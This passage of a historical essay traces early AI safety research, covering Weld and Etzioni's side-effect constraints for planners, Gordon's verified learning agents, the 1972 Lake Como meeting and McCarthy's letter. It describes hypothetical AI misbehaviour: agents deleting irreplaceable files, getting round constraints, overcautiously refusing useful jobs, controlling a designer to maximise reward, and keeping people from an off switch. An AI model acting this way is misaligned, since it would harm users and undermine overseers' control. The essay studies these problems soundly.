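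One of their examples is a construction robot that fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. Another is a "softbot", a robot made only of software, whose owner tells it to bring disk use below 90%. It succeeds by deleting irreplaceable documents.

For example, suppose a 1,000-megabyte disk holds 950 megabytes of files, including a 60-megabyte thesis with no other copy and 60 megabytes of old logs that are also saved on tape. Deleting either one brings disk use down to 89%. Nothing in the planner's goal favors deleting the logs, because the goal is defined only by the percentage.

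The two researchers considered giving the agent a score for every possible state of the world, so that it would rank losing the thesis below losing the logs. But the planner would then have to find the best plan instead of any acceptable one, which in the worst case would mean examining every possible plan. Requiring the agent to prove each action harmless before acting would also take too long. They settled for two simpler kinds of constraint, which can express less but take little computation to check.

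The first is called *dont-disturb*. The user supplies a condition C, and the agent must obey this rule:

if C is true of something at the start, C must still be true of it after every action

For the disk, C could be "this file is on tape, or it still exists". The agent may then delete the logs but not the thesis. It doesn't have to make C true where it was already false. If the user wants private files kept private and one of them is already open to everybody, the agent can leave that file alone, but it must not expose another. These constraints can never contradict each other, however many the user writes, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

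The planner enforces the constraint while it builds the plan. Before adding an action, it checks each of the action's effects against every constraint to determine when they would conflict. Deleting the thesis means it no longer exists, which violates the constraint unless the thesis is on tape. The planner can respond to a conflict in four ways.

| Response | When the planner can use it | Does it work for the thesis? |
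|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start, as when the agent deletes a temporary file that it made itself | No, because the thesis existed at the start |
| Confront | The harmful effect happens only in certain circumstances, and the planner can prevent them | No, because deleting a file always removes it |
| Evade | The planner can keep the constraint true in some other way | Yes, by copying the thesis to tape first |
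| Refuse | Always | Yes, by dropping this action and looking for another plan, such as deleting the logs |

If there are no logs and no tape drive, and every other file is just as valuable, the agent disobeys its owner because safety takes priority over orders, as in Asimov's stories.

Sometimes *dont-disturb* is too strict. An agent that has to search compressed files must uncompress them first, and the owner only wants them compressed again afterwards. For such cases Weld and Etzioni defined *restore*, which requires the condition to be true again when the plan is finished. Orders take priority over *restore*, so an agent will leave the condition unrestored if there is no other way to do what it was told.

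The planner handles *restore* by first finding a safe plan for the goal, then adding steps to clean up. It abandons any cleanup it can't achieve. If two actions would achieve the goal and the planner chooses the one that makes a permanent mess, it won't go back and try the other. Weld and Etzioni found that this problem didn't arise in the cases they had looked at, such as searching old mail. They thought this was because people can undo most actions on a computer or in a kitchen.

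Their other results are mostly about computing time. The time for one check grows with the number of effects the action has times the number of parts in the constraint, so ten effects and a five-part constraint need at most about fifty comparisons. The effect on the whole search is harder to predict, because ruling out some actions may shorten it but may also force the planner to look much further for a safe plan, or to search forever. They didn't report any timings.

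### What the constraints leave out

The user has to list everything that matters, because a constraint about documents doesn't protect photographs. Even the thesis isn't safe, since the agent could free the same space by emptying the file without deleting it. The user could add a constraint about the file's contents, but that might miss something too. Minsky's robot Robin got around its censor in much the same way. Good's 1982 plan to teach a machine ethics by example would have spared people from writing a list.

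The agent's information about the world also has to be correct. If its records show the thesis on tape but the tape is blank, it will delete the thesis without breaking any rule that it can check. Brian Cantwell Smith had described this problem with the example of the moon and the missile warning system. Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent knows everything relevant about its starting point, that every action does exactly what its description says, and that only the agent's actions change anything. These assumptions were standard in planning, but the last is strange for a law about protecting people, because it excludes any changes those people make themselves.

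Weld and Etzioni's "The First Law of Robotics" (1994) largely leaves out the First Law's inaction clause, which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm by failing to act. The paper suggests that a constraint could name the people whose behaviour it covers. Under a constraint that named a man called Sam, the agent would also clean up after him and stop him from deleting his own files. But the agent doesn't know what Sam is trying to do, and might tidy up while he is still working. It might also refuse useful jobs and spend all its time looking for accidents to prevent. The inaction clause also motivates Prime Intellect, the AI in Roger Williams's novel.

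None of this would restrain a superintelligence. The planner follows its constraints because it has no action for changing them, while a machine that could rewrite its own program might have one. Weld and Etzioni worried about lost files and blocked roads, and warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless researchers could make them safe. Their references include Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround" but nothing by Wiener, Good, Minsky or Clarke. Still, Wiener had described the same problem in 1960, that of an agent destroying whatever its goal leaves out, and Weld and Etzioni had turned a small part of it into something a graduate student could work on.

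The last chapter of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), a textbook of more than 900 pages by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, has a short section headed "What If We Do Succeed?" The section raises that question but gives students no technical problem to solve.

### Who answered the call?

Diana Gordon, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, answered it six years later for agents that learn. Such an agent may obey every constraint when it is deployed and then learn a behavior that breaks one. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2000) represents an agent's plan as a set of states with permitted moves between them. In her example, one rover on another planet collects samples, a second carries them to a lander, and the lander sends data to Earth.

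A method called model checking can search every state such a plan can reach and find out whether the agents ever do something forbidden. But the agents would have to repeat the search each time one of them learned something, perhaps in an emergency. Gordon's first result was that some changes never need a new check. If learning only removes a permitted move, the agents can't reach any new states, so a plan that was free of forbidden actions stays that way.

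Adding a move can break a rule, so for those cases Gordon wrote programs that recheck only the part of the plan that has changed. In the test with the largest speedup, a full check took about 48 minutes and the new program took six millionths of a second, nearly half a billion times faster. The new program made mistakes in the safer direction, and half of its predictions in that test were false alarms, which would make the agent give up a harmless improvement.

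The method works only for small plans. Three agents with 45 states each have 91,125 combinations of states, and a fourth would raise that to about four million. Gordon also pointed out that the First Law is too general to check directly, so somebody first has to turn it into specific rules such as "Never delete a user's file." She ended by asking which rules would best express Asimov's laws, and wrote that Weld and Etzioni had made some suggestions but "much more remains to be done".

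In 2001, David Pynadath and Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California presented "Revisiting Asimov's First Law: A Response to the Call to Arms". They worked on adjustable autonomy, in which an agent decides when to hand control to somebody else, usually a person. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes when to do this as arguably the fundamental question in the area. The agent can weigh the probable results of each choice and pick the one with the best average outcome. Pynadath and Tambe let people add constraints that forbid or require certain behaviour, even if the agent's calculation favours something else. They proved that their method enforces the constraints and tried it in a real deployment.

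This relaxed one of the 1994 assumptions, because actions no longer had to have perfectly predictable results. *Asimovian Multiagents* (Schurr, Varakantham and colleagues, 2007), which Tambe wrote with four other researchers, addressed a second assumption by applying the first two laws to teams of people and agents who lack full information about the world. The paper cites Weld and Etzioni, Gordon, and Pynadath and Tambe, so at least one person who continued the work had read each of the earlier papers.

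This is a small line of research, but it falls well short of systematic attention. Only three papers in thirteen years took up the call directly, and Tambe co-wrote two of them. They made progress on the assumptions that planning researchers already disliked, such as perfect prediction and complete information. They made much less progress on what counts as harm, since Schurr and colleagues still had to define it concretely, and did so differently for each of their two applications. Money doesn't seem to have been the obstacle, at least at the start, since the US Office of Naval Research helped fund both the 1994 paper and Gordon's.

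### Side effects return

Researchers returned to the problem in the 2010s under the name "side effects". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists avoiding side effects as one of five practical research problems. By then many AI systems learned from rewards instead of searching for a plan, but a reward, like a goal, can leave things out.

Many of the new methods try to do without the user's list. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss a penalty for changing the world too much, whatever the change is. In its simplest form, the agent tries to maximise

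reward for the task − λ × size of the agent's impact

where λ sets how heavily impact counts. The owner of the disk no longer has to mention the thesis, but somebody has to decide how to measure impact. If the measure counts deleted files, an agent will delete one 60-megabyte thesis sooner than sixty worthless files of one megabyte each. Lindner and colleagues find the early results promising for some kinds of side effect, with important difficulties remaining.

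Another approach is to ask the user. In Zhang, Durfee and Singh's *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, the agent looks for a plan whose side effects it already knows to be safe. If it can't find one, it asks the user about as few other side effects as possible. The user can then answer a few questions instead of writing a long list of side effects, as long as the agent can foresee the ones it ought to ask about.

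Planning researchers took longer to return to the subject. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) observes that nearly all the recent work on side effects was about other kinds of system, and proposes the problem to planning researchers as a challenge. Weld and Etzioni had put it to the same community 28 years earlier. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, drop the assumption that the agent is alone and judge a side effect by how it changes others' ability to act. In one of their examples, a truck leaks oil wherever it drives, and animals can't enter those places afterwards. Planning programs have also become better at avoiding prohibited situations. Steinmetz and colleagues (2022), in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, enable a planner to detect early that it is heading for such a situation, though a person still has to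 specify the situation.

Weld has continued to ask what a robot should count as harm. I-Connect007's *Be Careful What You Tell Your Robot to Do, Expert Warns* reports a later talk in which he imagined a household robot told to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot might make messes to have more to clean.

Some engineers still respond to Asimov by writing lists of rules. *AutoRT* (2024) describes robots that follow a written constitution based on his laws. The constitution omits the clause against allowing harm through inaction, partly because the robots can do so little. It also ranks self-protection above obedience, because people were more likely to endanger the robots than the robots were to endanger people. The remaining rules are much more specific and forbid a robot to attempt tasks involving people or animals, touch anything sharp or electrical, or lift anything heavier than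 a book.

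## Why did researchers who saw the risk postpone dealing with it?

A failure to notice the danger doesn't fully explain the delay, because Good and Minsky had noticed it, and so had John McCarthy, who organised the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College where AI got its name. In 1972 McCarthy described a machine that learns to control its own designer, but he still concluded that policy could wait. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the pioneers of AI expected machines to reach human intelligence fairly soon, but mostly did not consider what would happen once machines surpassed it, and mostly gave safety no serious thought or even lip service.

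### Samuel's reply to Wiener

Arthur Samuel of IBM considered the danger and denied it. In 1960 Wiener warned that machines might pursue the wrong purpose too fast for anyone to stop them, and one of his main examples was Samuel's checkers program. Samuel published a refutation later that year. He wrote that a machine has no will, and that whatever it seems to intend is either what its programmer intended or a subsidiary intention derived from the programmer's by following the programmer's rules. He could imagine programs that changed those rules, and even machines that designed better machines, but he thought they would do so only because somebody had told them how.

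The obvious objection is that Samuel's own checkers program learned to play at the level of a good county player, far better than Samuel himself. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, thought this had helped to discredit the cruder versions of the doctrine that "you only get out what you put in".

Samuel's version could account for learning, however. He could answer that he had put in the method of learning, and that the program still only tried to win at checkers. That is true, but it doesn't remove Wiener's worry, because it explains where a machine's purposes come from without showing that people would like them. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory goes bankrupt because the machine carries out the very intention he gave it. Samuel's subsidiary intentions can also cause trouble. A machine that has orders to finish a job, and rules for working out what would help,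 can derive the aim of keeping people away from its off switch, as Minsky's fictional robot Robin later did, even if the machine has no will and no programmer wanted this.

A researcher who agreed with Samuel had no special problem to study, since on his view careful programming would be enough. But the researchers who met in Italy twelve years later thought there was a problem.

### Ten men on Lake Como

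Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, reconstructed this meeting from archives historians had not used before. It took place at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como, from 11 to 15 June 1972. Donald Michie, who directed the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh University, spent almost two years arranging it with the Rockefeller Foundation, which funded it. During the war, Michie had broken codes at Bletchley Park, where he and Good were close friends.

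Ten men took part. Michie, McCarthy and Cordell Green of Stanford, Peter Landin of Queen Mary College in London and John Alan Robinson of Syracuse worked in universities. Robert Taylor and Daniel Bobrow came from Xerox, Peter Will from IBM and Takayasu Ito from Mitsubishi Electric. The tenth was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie invited as a "lay assessor" because Balfour was personally interested in the subject. Michie insisted that his wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, was also a full member, but the villa's director, William Olson, counted her among the visiting wives, and Green left her out of his outline of the discussion. Olson thought the group badly needed "social anthropologists, political scientists, and philosophers".

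Margaret Boden, a philosopher and historian of AI, had written that McCarthy refused to come because it was too soon to speculate. Powell, however, found McCarthy listed as an expert speaker in the foundation's records. Boden's mistake is easy to understand, since McCarthy did say it was too soon.

The group almost certainly knew about the idea of superhuman machines, because Michie included Good's paper on the first ultraintelligent machine in the readings, though he left out Wiener's 1960 article. He took the meeting's theme from a paper by Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had recently left Edinburgh. Gregory argued that the important effects of a technology often arise where nobody expects them. In his example, horse-drawn buses led builders to put up poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, and the residents fell ill. He also thought that the most important questions were about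 moral responsibility, which numbers could not settle. Gregory did not attend, and Michie gave everyone a questionnaire asking for forecasts.

Green's outline lists the risks they discussed. People might lose their freedom by handing decisions to machines or lose control of systems too complex to understand, and the automatic networks that run cities might disregard human values. "Political megalomaniacs" might also use the machines, democracies might use them to watch and coerce their citizens, and countries might enter a "cut-throat competition" to build them.

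Michie described the urban networks in *Nature* the following February. He expected engineers to connect the computers that ran telephones, electricity, sewage, traffic, police and banks, and later to add the ability to plan and decide. City dwellers might then depend on systems that nobody could fully understand or control. This could happen without any machine being cleverer than a person. Michie's concern is close to Leslie's later worry that a network people need to survive might break down.

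The group also suggested that governments might control access to large databases, auditors might check programs, and researchers might write "program-understanding programs", which would examine other programs and help people see what they do. This last idea was a technical research problem that directly addressed the loss of control, although people would also have to be able to trust the program doing the examining. The group could not agree on whether people merging with computers into "mixed societies" was a risk, and the outline marks the prospect as controversial, perhaps good and perhaps bad.

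At the end they signed a joint conclusion, but nobody promised to do anything. They acknowledged that computing and automation were already having increasingly important social consequences, but said that machine intelligence needed more time before it would be "developed to any significant degree".

Michie told the readers of *Nature* that the outline was an early stage of a study that would take several years. He asked for £4,000 to continue the study for two years with the same people, though Balfour warned him that the others showed little support for this. He tried to hold a second conference on the Greek island of Spetses in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time he could not find enough money and participants. By then he was looking outside the field, and had invited an Oxford historian and Shirley Williams, a minister in Britain's Labour government. He raised the subject at a workshop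 in Leningrad in 1977, and at some point before 1984 he proposed an undergraduate course at Edinburgh that would include it.

### McCarthy's eleven points

McCarthy had told Michie in advance what he would argue. In his letter of 21 April 1972 he made eleven numbered points, and in the last he wrote of the conference that "we may just waste each other's time."

McCarthy begins by saying that people can probably make programs "more intelligent than humans in every way". He does not know how long this will take. He thinks researchers have probably not identified the fundamental problems yet and may need another Newton or Einstein, so it could take five years or five hundred. His third point is that robots and people will not be equal partners, as they are in science fiction, because a machine that equals a person will become much more intelligent with the next generation of computer. Bostrom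 says the pioneers overlooked exactly this possibility. It is a simpler route to superintelligence than Good's, because somebody only has to buy better hardware and the machine doesn't have to redesign itself.

He then calls two other visions from science fiction unlikely. He argues that robots will not come to want freedom or power, because human motivation is complicated and somebody would have to program it into them deliberately. He thinks it is easier and better to have robots tell people how to achieve goals within constraints. He also doubts that people will be startled by what happens after they hand decisions to computers. He expects safeguards to help people understand what will happen if they take a computer's advice, and AI to help them understand the results of different policies much better than they do now.

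Good's machine of 1970 needed only to give advice at first, so a machine that only gives advice may not be as much safer than one that acts as it sounds. Spelling out what "subject to constraints" means also takes a great deal of work. When Weld and Etzioni tried to specify such constraints in 1994, they needed a separate condition for everything the user wanted to keep.

The eighth point of McCarthy's own letter undermines his claim about power. In it, he considers a system that improves itself in ways that people do not understand. Its designer rewards it by pressing a button, and its goal is to have the button pressed as often as possible. McCarthy saw that the system might achieve this more easily by controlling the designer than by "catering to his whims". It could therefore seek power without having a human longing for it. Researchers now study this danger as "reward tampering". McCarthy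 said that the approach might be dangerous without precautions and understanding, but he considered existing attempts too primitive to matter and did not say how anyone would know when that had changed.

McCarthy preferred a different approach, in which people first work out what intelligence is and then program it into a computer. This was symbolic AI, and he thought it the likeliest to succeed. His conclusion follows from that preference:

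1. People will build human-level AI by understanding intelligence.
2. By the time they understand it well enough to build it, they will also know much more about the consequences of different policies.
3. If they already have an intelligent system, they can ask it about those consequences.
4. So policy on human-level AI can wait.

The rest of McCarthy's letter is about subjects he found more uncertain or more urgent. He was most uncertain about what would happen to human motivation once people had learned everything and could do anything that physics allows. He considered whether scientists should refuse AI's help, as mountaineers refuse to take a helicopter to the summit, but decided that humanity had too many urgent problems for that. He also expected the AI that researchers already knew how to build to affect society less than computer terminals in people's homes, which proved correct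 for at least the rest of the century.

### Would understanding come first?

McCarthy's premise is reasonable for a program whose makers write its goals and rules by hand, because they can at least read what they have written. Even then, they may not know what the program will do. The designers of the warning system that mistook the moon for missiles understood their program but had forgotten to account for the moon.

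The premise fails for neural networks. Engineers need to understand training well enough to produce a working network, but they do not need to know how that network reaches its answers. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) quotes Stuart Russell's remark in *Human Compatible* (2019) that researchers were only beginning to learn how to analyse even the simplest decision-making systems. According to the paper, they have probably not made much progress since, although people in the field now consider self-improving AI a real possibility. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI's capabilities may rapidly outrun people's ability to understand or control it. So the people closest to building such systems do not expect to be in the position McCarthy described.

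He can hardly be blamed for failing to predict which method would win, and he did name the dangerous alternative. His mistake was relying on everyone to take the approach he favoured when he could not make them. A company that finds a faster method has a reason to use it even if no one understands the results. The signatories of 2026 complain of this pressure, and the group at Serbelloni had listed international competition among its risks.

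McCarthy's guess about timing also matters more than he allowed. Suppose that safeguards would take twenty years to work out. If every year between 5 and 500 years away is an equally likely date for human-level AI, the chance that it arrives before the safeguards is

(20 − 5) ÷ (500 − 5) ≈ 3%

But someone that uncertain might instead think that each doubling of the wait is equally likely, so that AI is as likely to take between 5 and 10 years as between 250 and 500. Then the chance is

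log(20 ÷ 5) ÷ log(500 ÷ 5) ≈ 30%

McCarthy did not say which he meant. Postponing the work is fairly reasonable on the first reading but reckless on the second. On either reading, his third point implies that people would have only one generation of computers (several years, by the standards of 1972) between a machine as intelligent as its makers and one far more intelligent.

Asking the machine for a policy would not save much time, because people would first have to be sure that its advice was honest. If it had learned to control its designer, its advice on how to control machines could not be trusted.

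### A poll of sixty-seven computer scientists

The ten men by the lake may not have been typical of their field. Michie also published the results of a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. When asked about the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately "take over" human affairs, about half of those who answered called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

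This is stronger evidence against Bostrom than the meeting. He allowed for exceptions, but nearly half of a sample of the field is too many to be exceptions. The poll also casts doubt on his idea that these researchers thought human-level AI was imminent. They divided roughly evenly between expecting it in 20 years, in 50 years and in more than 50. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counted 63 answers with a median of 50 years, longer than the median in almost every survey since. She warns that respondents seem to have had only about five dates to choose from, so someone who expected it in 35 years might have ticked 50.

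The poll has other weaknesses. Michie did not report how he had selected the 67 people or how many of them skipped the question about takeover. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself, though the questions match the ones he had handed out at Serbelloni. Respondents may have read "substantial" as one chance in fifty or one in two. The question also did not say that a takeover would be bad, so some people who called the risk substantial may not have minded it, particularly if they held the successor view.

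Recent surveys use different questions. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. One question was how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. This question is narrower than Michie's because it covers only disasters, but it is also broader because it includes a disaster in which people use AI to kill everyone without a machine taking over.

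Comparing the two surveys cannot show whether researchers became more worried, because nobody knows what probability the 1972 respondents would have counted as substantial. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. If a 10% chance counts as substantial, the share of worried researchers had barely changed since 1972. If 5% counts too, it had grown to at least half. Even so, the comparison makes it hard to argue that hardly any researchers were worried in 1972.

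Critics also object to the modern wording. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part because many of the questions assumed the perspective of people who already feared extinction. Only about one in seven of the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited replied. In response to such criticism, AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that four versions of the question gave similar results, with a median of 5% for most of them and 10% for one. Small changes of wording therefore made little difference, but this comparison can't show how the people who stayed away would have answered.

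The wording of the survey questions greatly affected the dates. The median answer for when machines could do human work was 2047. The answer for when they would have fully automated human labour was more than 69 years later, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Grace's comparison of dates from 1972 with later ones therefore needs some caution too.

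Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. In his poll, Michie asked people to predict the future but, as far as his report shows, never asked whether anyone should change it. The discussion at Serbelloni was also largely limited to prediction.

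### Threatened money and faith in AI

Powell says the group took no action mainly because its members feared for their funding and trusted future AI to solve the problems it caused.

The threat to funding was real. In 1972 the mathematician James Lighthill submitted a report on AI to Britain's Science Research Council. He wanted money to go to industrial and biomedical applications instead of robots, and he criticised Michie's work in particular. Michie knew roughly what was coming. In April 1971 he had planned a conference entirely about threats, including unemployment, military dangers and damage to people's self-image. Its title referred to the "social responsibility" of researchers. By June 1972 the title referred to "social implications", and Green's outline gave benefits, including a "major (overwhelming)" contribution to science, about as much space as risks.

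The timing of the Lighthill report fits, and Powell says only that the report might have influenced Michie. It explains the rest of the group's behaviour much less well, because Lighthill was advising a British council and seven of the ten men had jobs in the United States or Japan. American money for basic research was also getting harder to find, but McCarthy's letter does not mention funding. If fear for their budgets had been the main reason for silence, Michie should have been the first to drop the subject, since he had the most to lose, but he kept trying to continue the discussion for years. The Rockefeller Foundation had also just shown that a researcher could get money to explore concerns about machines.

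The evidence for faith in AI is more direct, because McCarthy put his in writing. Green's outline contains a similar idea, that computers might filter and check proposals for new policies. People who could list the dangers so clearly felt no need to hurry because they expected to be much better equipped later, partly thanks to the machines. But the evidence comes mainly from one letter and one outline, and Powell leaves it to later research to determine how the two causes combined in each person.

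She also calls the claim that 1972 was too early disingenuous, since the same men were happy to speculate about the future. That seems too harsh on McCarthy, who could describe a danger and still honestly believe that nobody could do anything useful about it yet. His reasons were poor, but he seems to have believed them. He gave them at length, and someone mainly trying to please a funder would probably not have called the funder's conference a waste of time.

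Powell's criticism of the group is partly the opposite of Bostrom's. She thinks that the group, like many researchers today, concentrated on machines as intelligent as people and neglected harms that would arrive sooner. Both criticisms can be fair, since the group discussed distant machines without starting any research on them and paid too little attention to nearer ones.

### After the 1970s

Faith in future AI lasted into the 1980s. Solomonoff's 1985 plan to have intelligent machines predict the results of social policies closely resembles McCarthy's proposal, and Good hoped such machines would similarly help with philosophy. The evidence from 1972 therefore explains much of the later behavior of researchers who expected superhuman machines.

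But Muehlhauser found that few experts still discussed such machines as a near prospect. Someone who thinks the machines are a century away has enough reason to work on something else, even without McCarthy's argument about understanding. Fear for funding probably did return whenever the field's money ran short, during the so-called AI winters, but Lighthill's report cannot explain what an American doctoral student chose to study in 1992.

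That student would also have had trouble finding out what the Serbelloni group had discussed. Green's outline stayed unpublished in the archives, and Michie's account in *Nature* took up a few paragraphs at the end of a technical article. Powell found only one earlier mention of the conference by a historian, Boden, who got McCarthy's attendance wrong. Students on Michie's proposed course would have fared little better, because the only preliminary reading he recommended was a 1973 paper of forecasts, which appears to include the results of his own poll.

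## What occupied AI researchers and their critics instead?

In the 1980s, the money and excitement in AI centred on expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules from human specialists to a narrow task. AI researchers had turned to narrow tasks after promising far more than they could deliver, and the older ones worried about losing their funding again. People who worried about computers harming the public focused on false missile warnings, a radiation machine that burned its patients, and the effect of computers on jobs.

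### Promises that AI could not keep

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell told a meeting of operations researchers that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music. No computer beat the world chess champion in a match until 1997. After Simon and Newell published the talk, the mathematician Richard Bellman called their claims magnificent but "not scientific writing". *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) argues that such promises persuaded the Pentagon's new research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), to fund AI generously for a decade.

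By the early 1970s ARPA had lost patience and was cutting budgets. Moravec later recalled that the trouble had grown because researchers promised too much in their first proposals, felt unable to promise less in the next ones, and so promised more.

Historians disagree about how bad this first bust was. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM), Thomas Haigh points out that a leading association for AI researchers grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to about 3,500 in 1978, years that many accounts describe as a winter. In 1973 Congress stopped ARPA from paying for research without a direct military use, more because of Vietnam than because of AI. But Haigh accepts that any cuts fell hardest on a few famous laboratories, including Minsky's at MIT and McCarthy's at Stanford. So some of the researchers who had thought most about superhuman machines also had the most to lose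 by making another grand prediction.

Textbooks also became more modest. According to *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, another of Haigh's columns, published in Communications of the ACM, they dropped the dream of human-like machines with superhuman abilities once the early predictions had become embarrassing. Patrick Winston's widely used 1977 textbook gave the field two goals: to make computers more useful and to understand the principles that make intelligence possible. A student could learn AI from such books without finding out that some of its founders had expected machines to overtake people.

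### Rules from experts and a threat from Japan

Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who had studied under Simon, thought AI researchers should stop looking for general intelligence and copy what specialists know. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh describes how a "knowledge engineer" interviews a specialist, writes down rules, and runs the program on test cases. When the program gets a case wrong, the engineer follows the chain of rules back to the mistake and asks the specialist what to change. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred good rules were enough for a program to match a professional. The best-known commercial example, XCON, started with 480 rules for turning customers' orders into complete computer systems. Its owner, Digital Equipment Corporation, said that XCON and a related program saved it more than $40 million a year.

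Such programs gave people little reason to think about AI risk. XCON only configured computers. At worst, a mistake meant that a customer received the wrong parts, and an engineer could look for the rule responsible.

In a much more ambitious project of the time, Doug Lenat, who had taught at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, set out to write down an encyclopedia's worth of everyday knowledge for a program called Cyc. He estimated this would take about 2,000 years of human work. After that, he expected Cyc to learn everything else by reading, and perhaps to invent new methods.

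Feigenbaum also had a plan to fund all this. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year, $500 million effort to build a new kind of computer, based loosely on his expert systems. Speaking at the launch in Tokyo, Feigenbaum praised the project and called for more international cooperation. According to Garvey, he then went home and toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about it. In a 1983 book with the writer Pamela McCorduck, he said that Japan could reduce the United States to "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". Within months American companies had formed a research consortium, which paid for Cyc, and DARPA had started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which eventually cost about $1 billion. Britain and Europe started their own programmes.

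Garvey considers the threat empty, since the Japanese project included no plans for commercial products. The episode still shows that fear of AI could raise a lot of money in 1983. But the fear was that another country would build intelligent machines first, and the proposed remedy was to build them faster.

### The first warning of an AI winter

In 1984 the field's main American conference, held in Austin, Texas, was starting to feel like a trade show. McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985), in *The Dark Ages of AI*, record a panel there about what might go wrong. Drew McDermott of Yale opened with a worst case. In five years' time, DARPA's driverless vehicles fail, Japan gives up, every startup goes under, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects because nobody will pay for AI. Some people already called this the "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists had recently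 warned about. (Someone had asked McDermott whether a nuclear winter was what happened when the money for nuclear weapons ran out.)

In 1984 money was not yet short. Roger Schank, also of Yale, said a DARPA official had told him that the agency had more research money than there were researchers to spend it. Schank was more worried about people. Universities could not compete with companies that hired anyone who had read a book on AI, and young researchers were coming to believe that a doctorate meant building one more expert system. When a colleague had told him ten years earlier that he was promising too much, Schank had answered that he could do it all in ten years. He now admitted that he might not manage it in fifty. So a lack of money can't explain why nobody was studying AI risk at that point. The field had too few people even for the hard problems it already recognised.

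Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, spoke longest about dangers to people outside the field. He had just attended a seminar run by Isaac Asimov, where members of the public, with Minsky among their advisers, tried to write a "human impact statement" for AI. They feared that computers would spy on them, turn them into cogs or replace them. Waldrop called the fear of being replaced the "Frankenstein Anxiety", by which he meant losing a job, not being killed by a monster. He asked AI researchers to think soberly about such problems and take a position as a community. He said people expected physicists to care about arms control and chemists about toxic waste, and AI researchers should be no different.

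Schank spoke next and called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". None of the other panellists took up Waldrop's suggestion. When these researchers discussed a disaster, they meant a disaster for the field of AI, and the audience asked mainly about business, training and bad journalism.

That disaster arrived roughly on McDermott's schedule. DARPA abandoned its driverless vehicle at the end of 1987. Companies that had bought expert systems to save on experts had to hire new ones to maintain the rules, and by 1989 Digital Equipment had 59 technical staff doing this. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and kept falling until about 1999, according to Haigh's Communications of the ACM column *Between the Booms*. Grants became harder to get, which left fewer places for doctoral students. Rodney Brooks, who took over MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, complained that nobody talked about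 replicating all of human intelligence any more and that the field had retreated into "specialized subproblems".

A student in the 1990s had good reason to avoid AI risk. Taking it seriously meant saying that machines might become superhuman, and AI researchers blamed claims like that for their field's troubles.

### Who was still making forecasts?

Muehlhauser looked for evidence that the AI boom of the early 1980s was about human-level AI and found very little. A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened by saying that genuine machine intelligence would rank with the Industrial Revolution in importance, but it was mostly about how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. Two years later the same writer said that expert systems had no better claim to intelligence than many ordinary programs.

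He also examined 65 published forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. Only three date from between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three estimated when computers would match the computing power of the brain, and had little to do with expert systems. Another 18 came from one circle of futurists who emerged in the 1990s on mailing lists such as the Extropians'.

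These numbers fit the idea that AI researchers had stopped discussing human-level machines and left the subject to outsiders. But Muehlhauser warns against drawing strong conclusions from the collection. Contractors working with Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, compiled it, and they probably included the forecasts that were easiest for them to find. People who knew the machine learning community better might have found different ones. The collection also seems to have missed some forecasts. Solomonoff's detailed 1985 timetable, for example, is not among the three. Still, even several more like it would make very few forecasts over two decades for a field with thousands of members.

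### False alarms and missile shields

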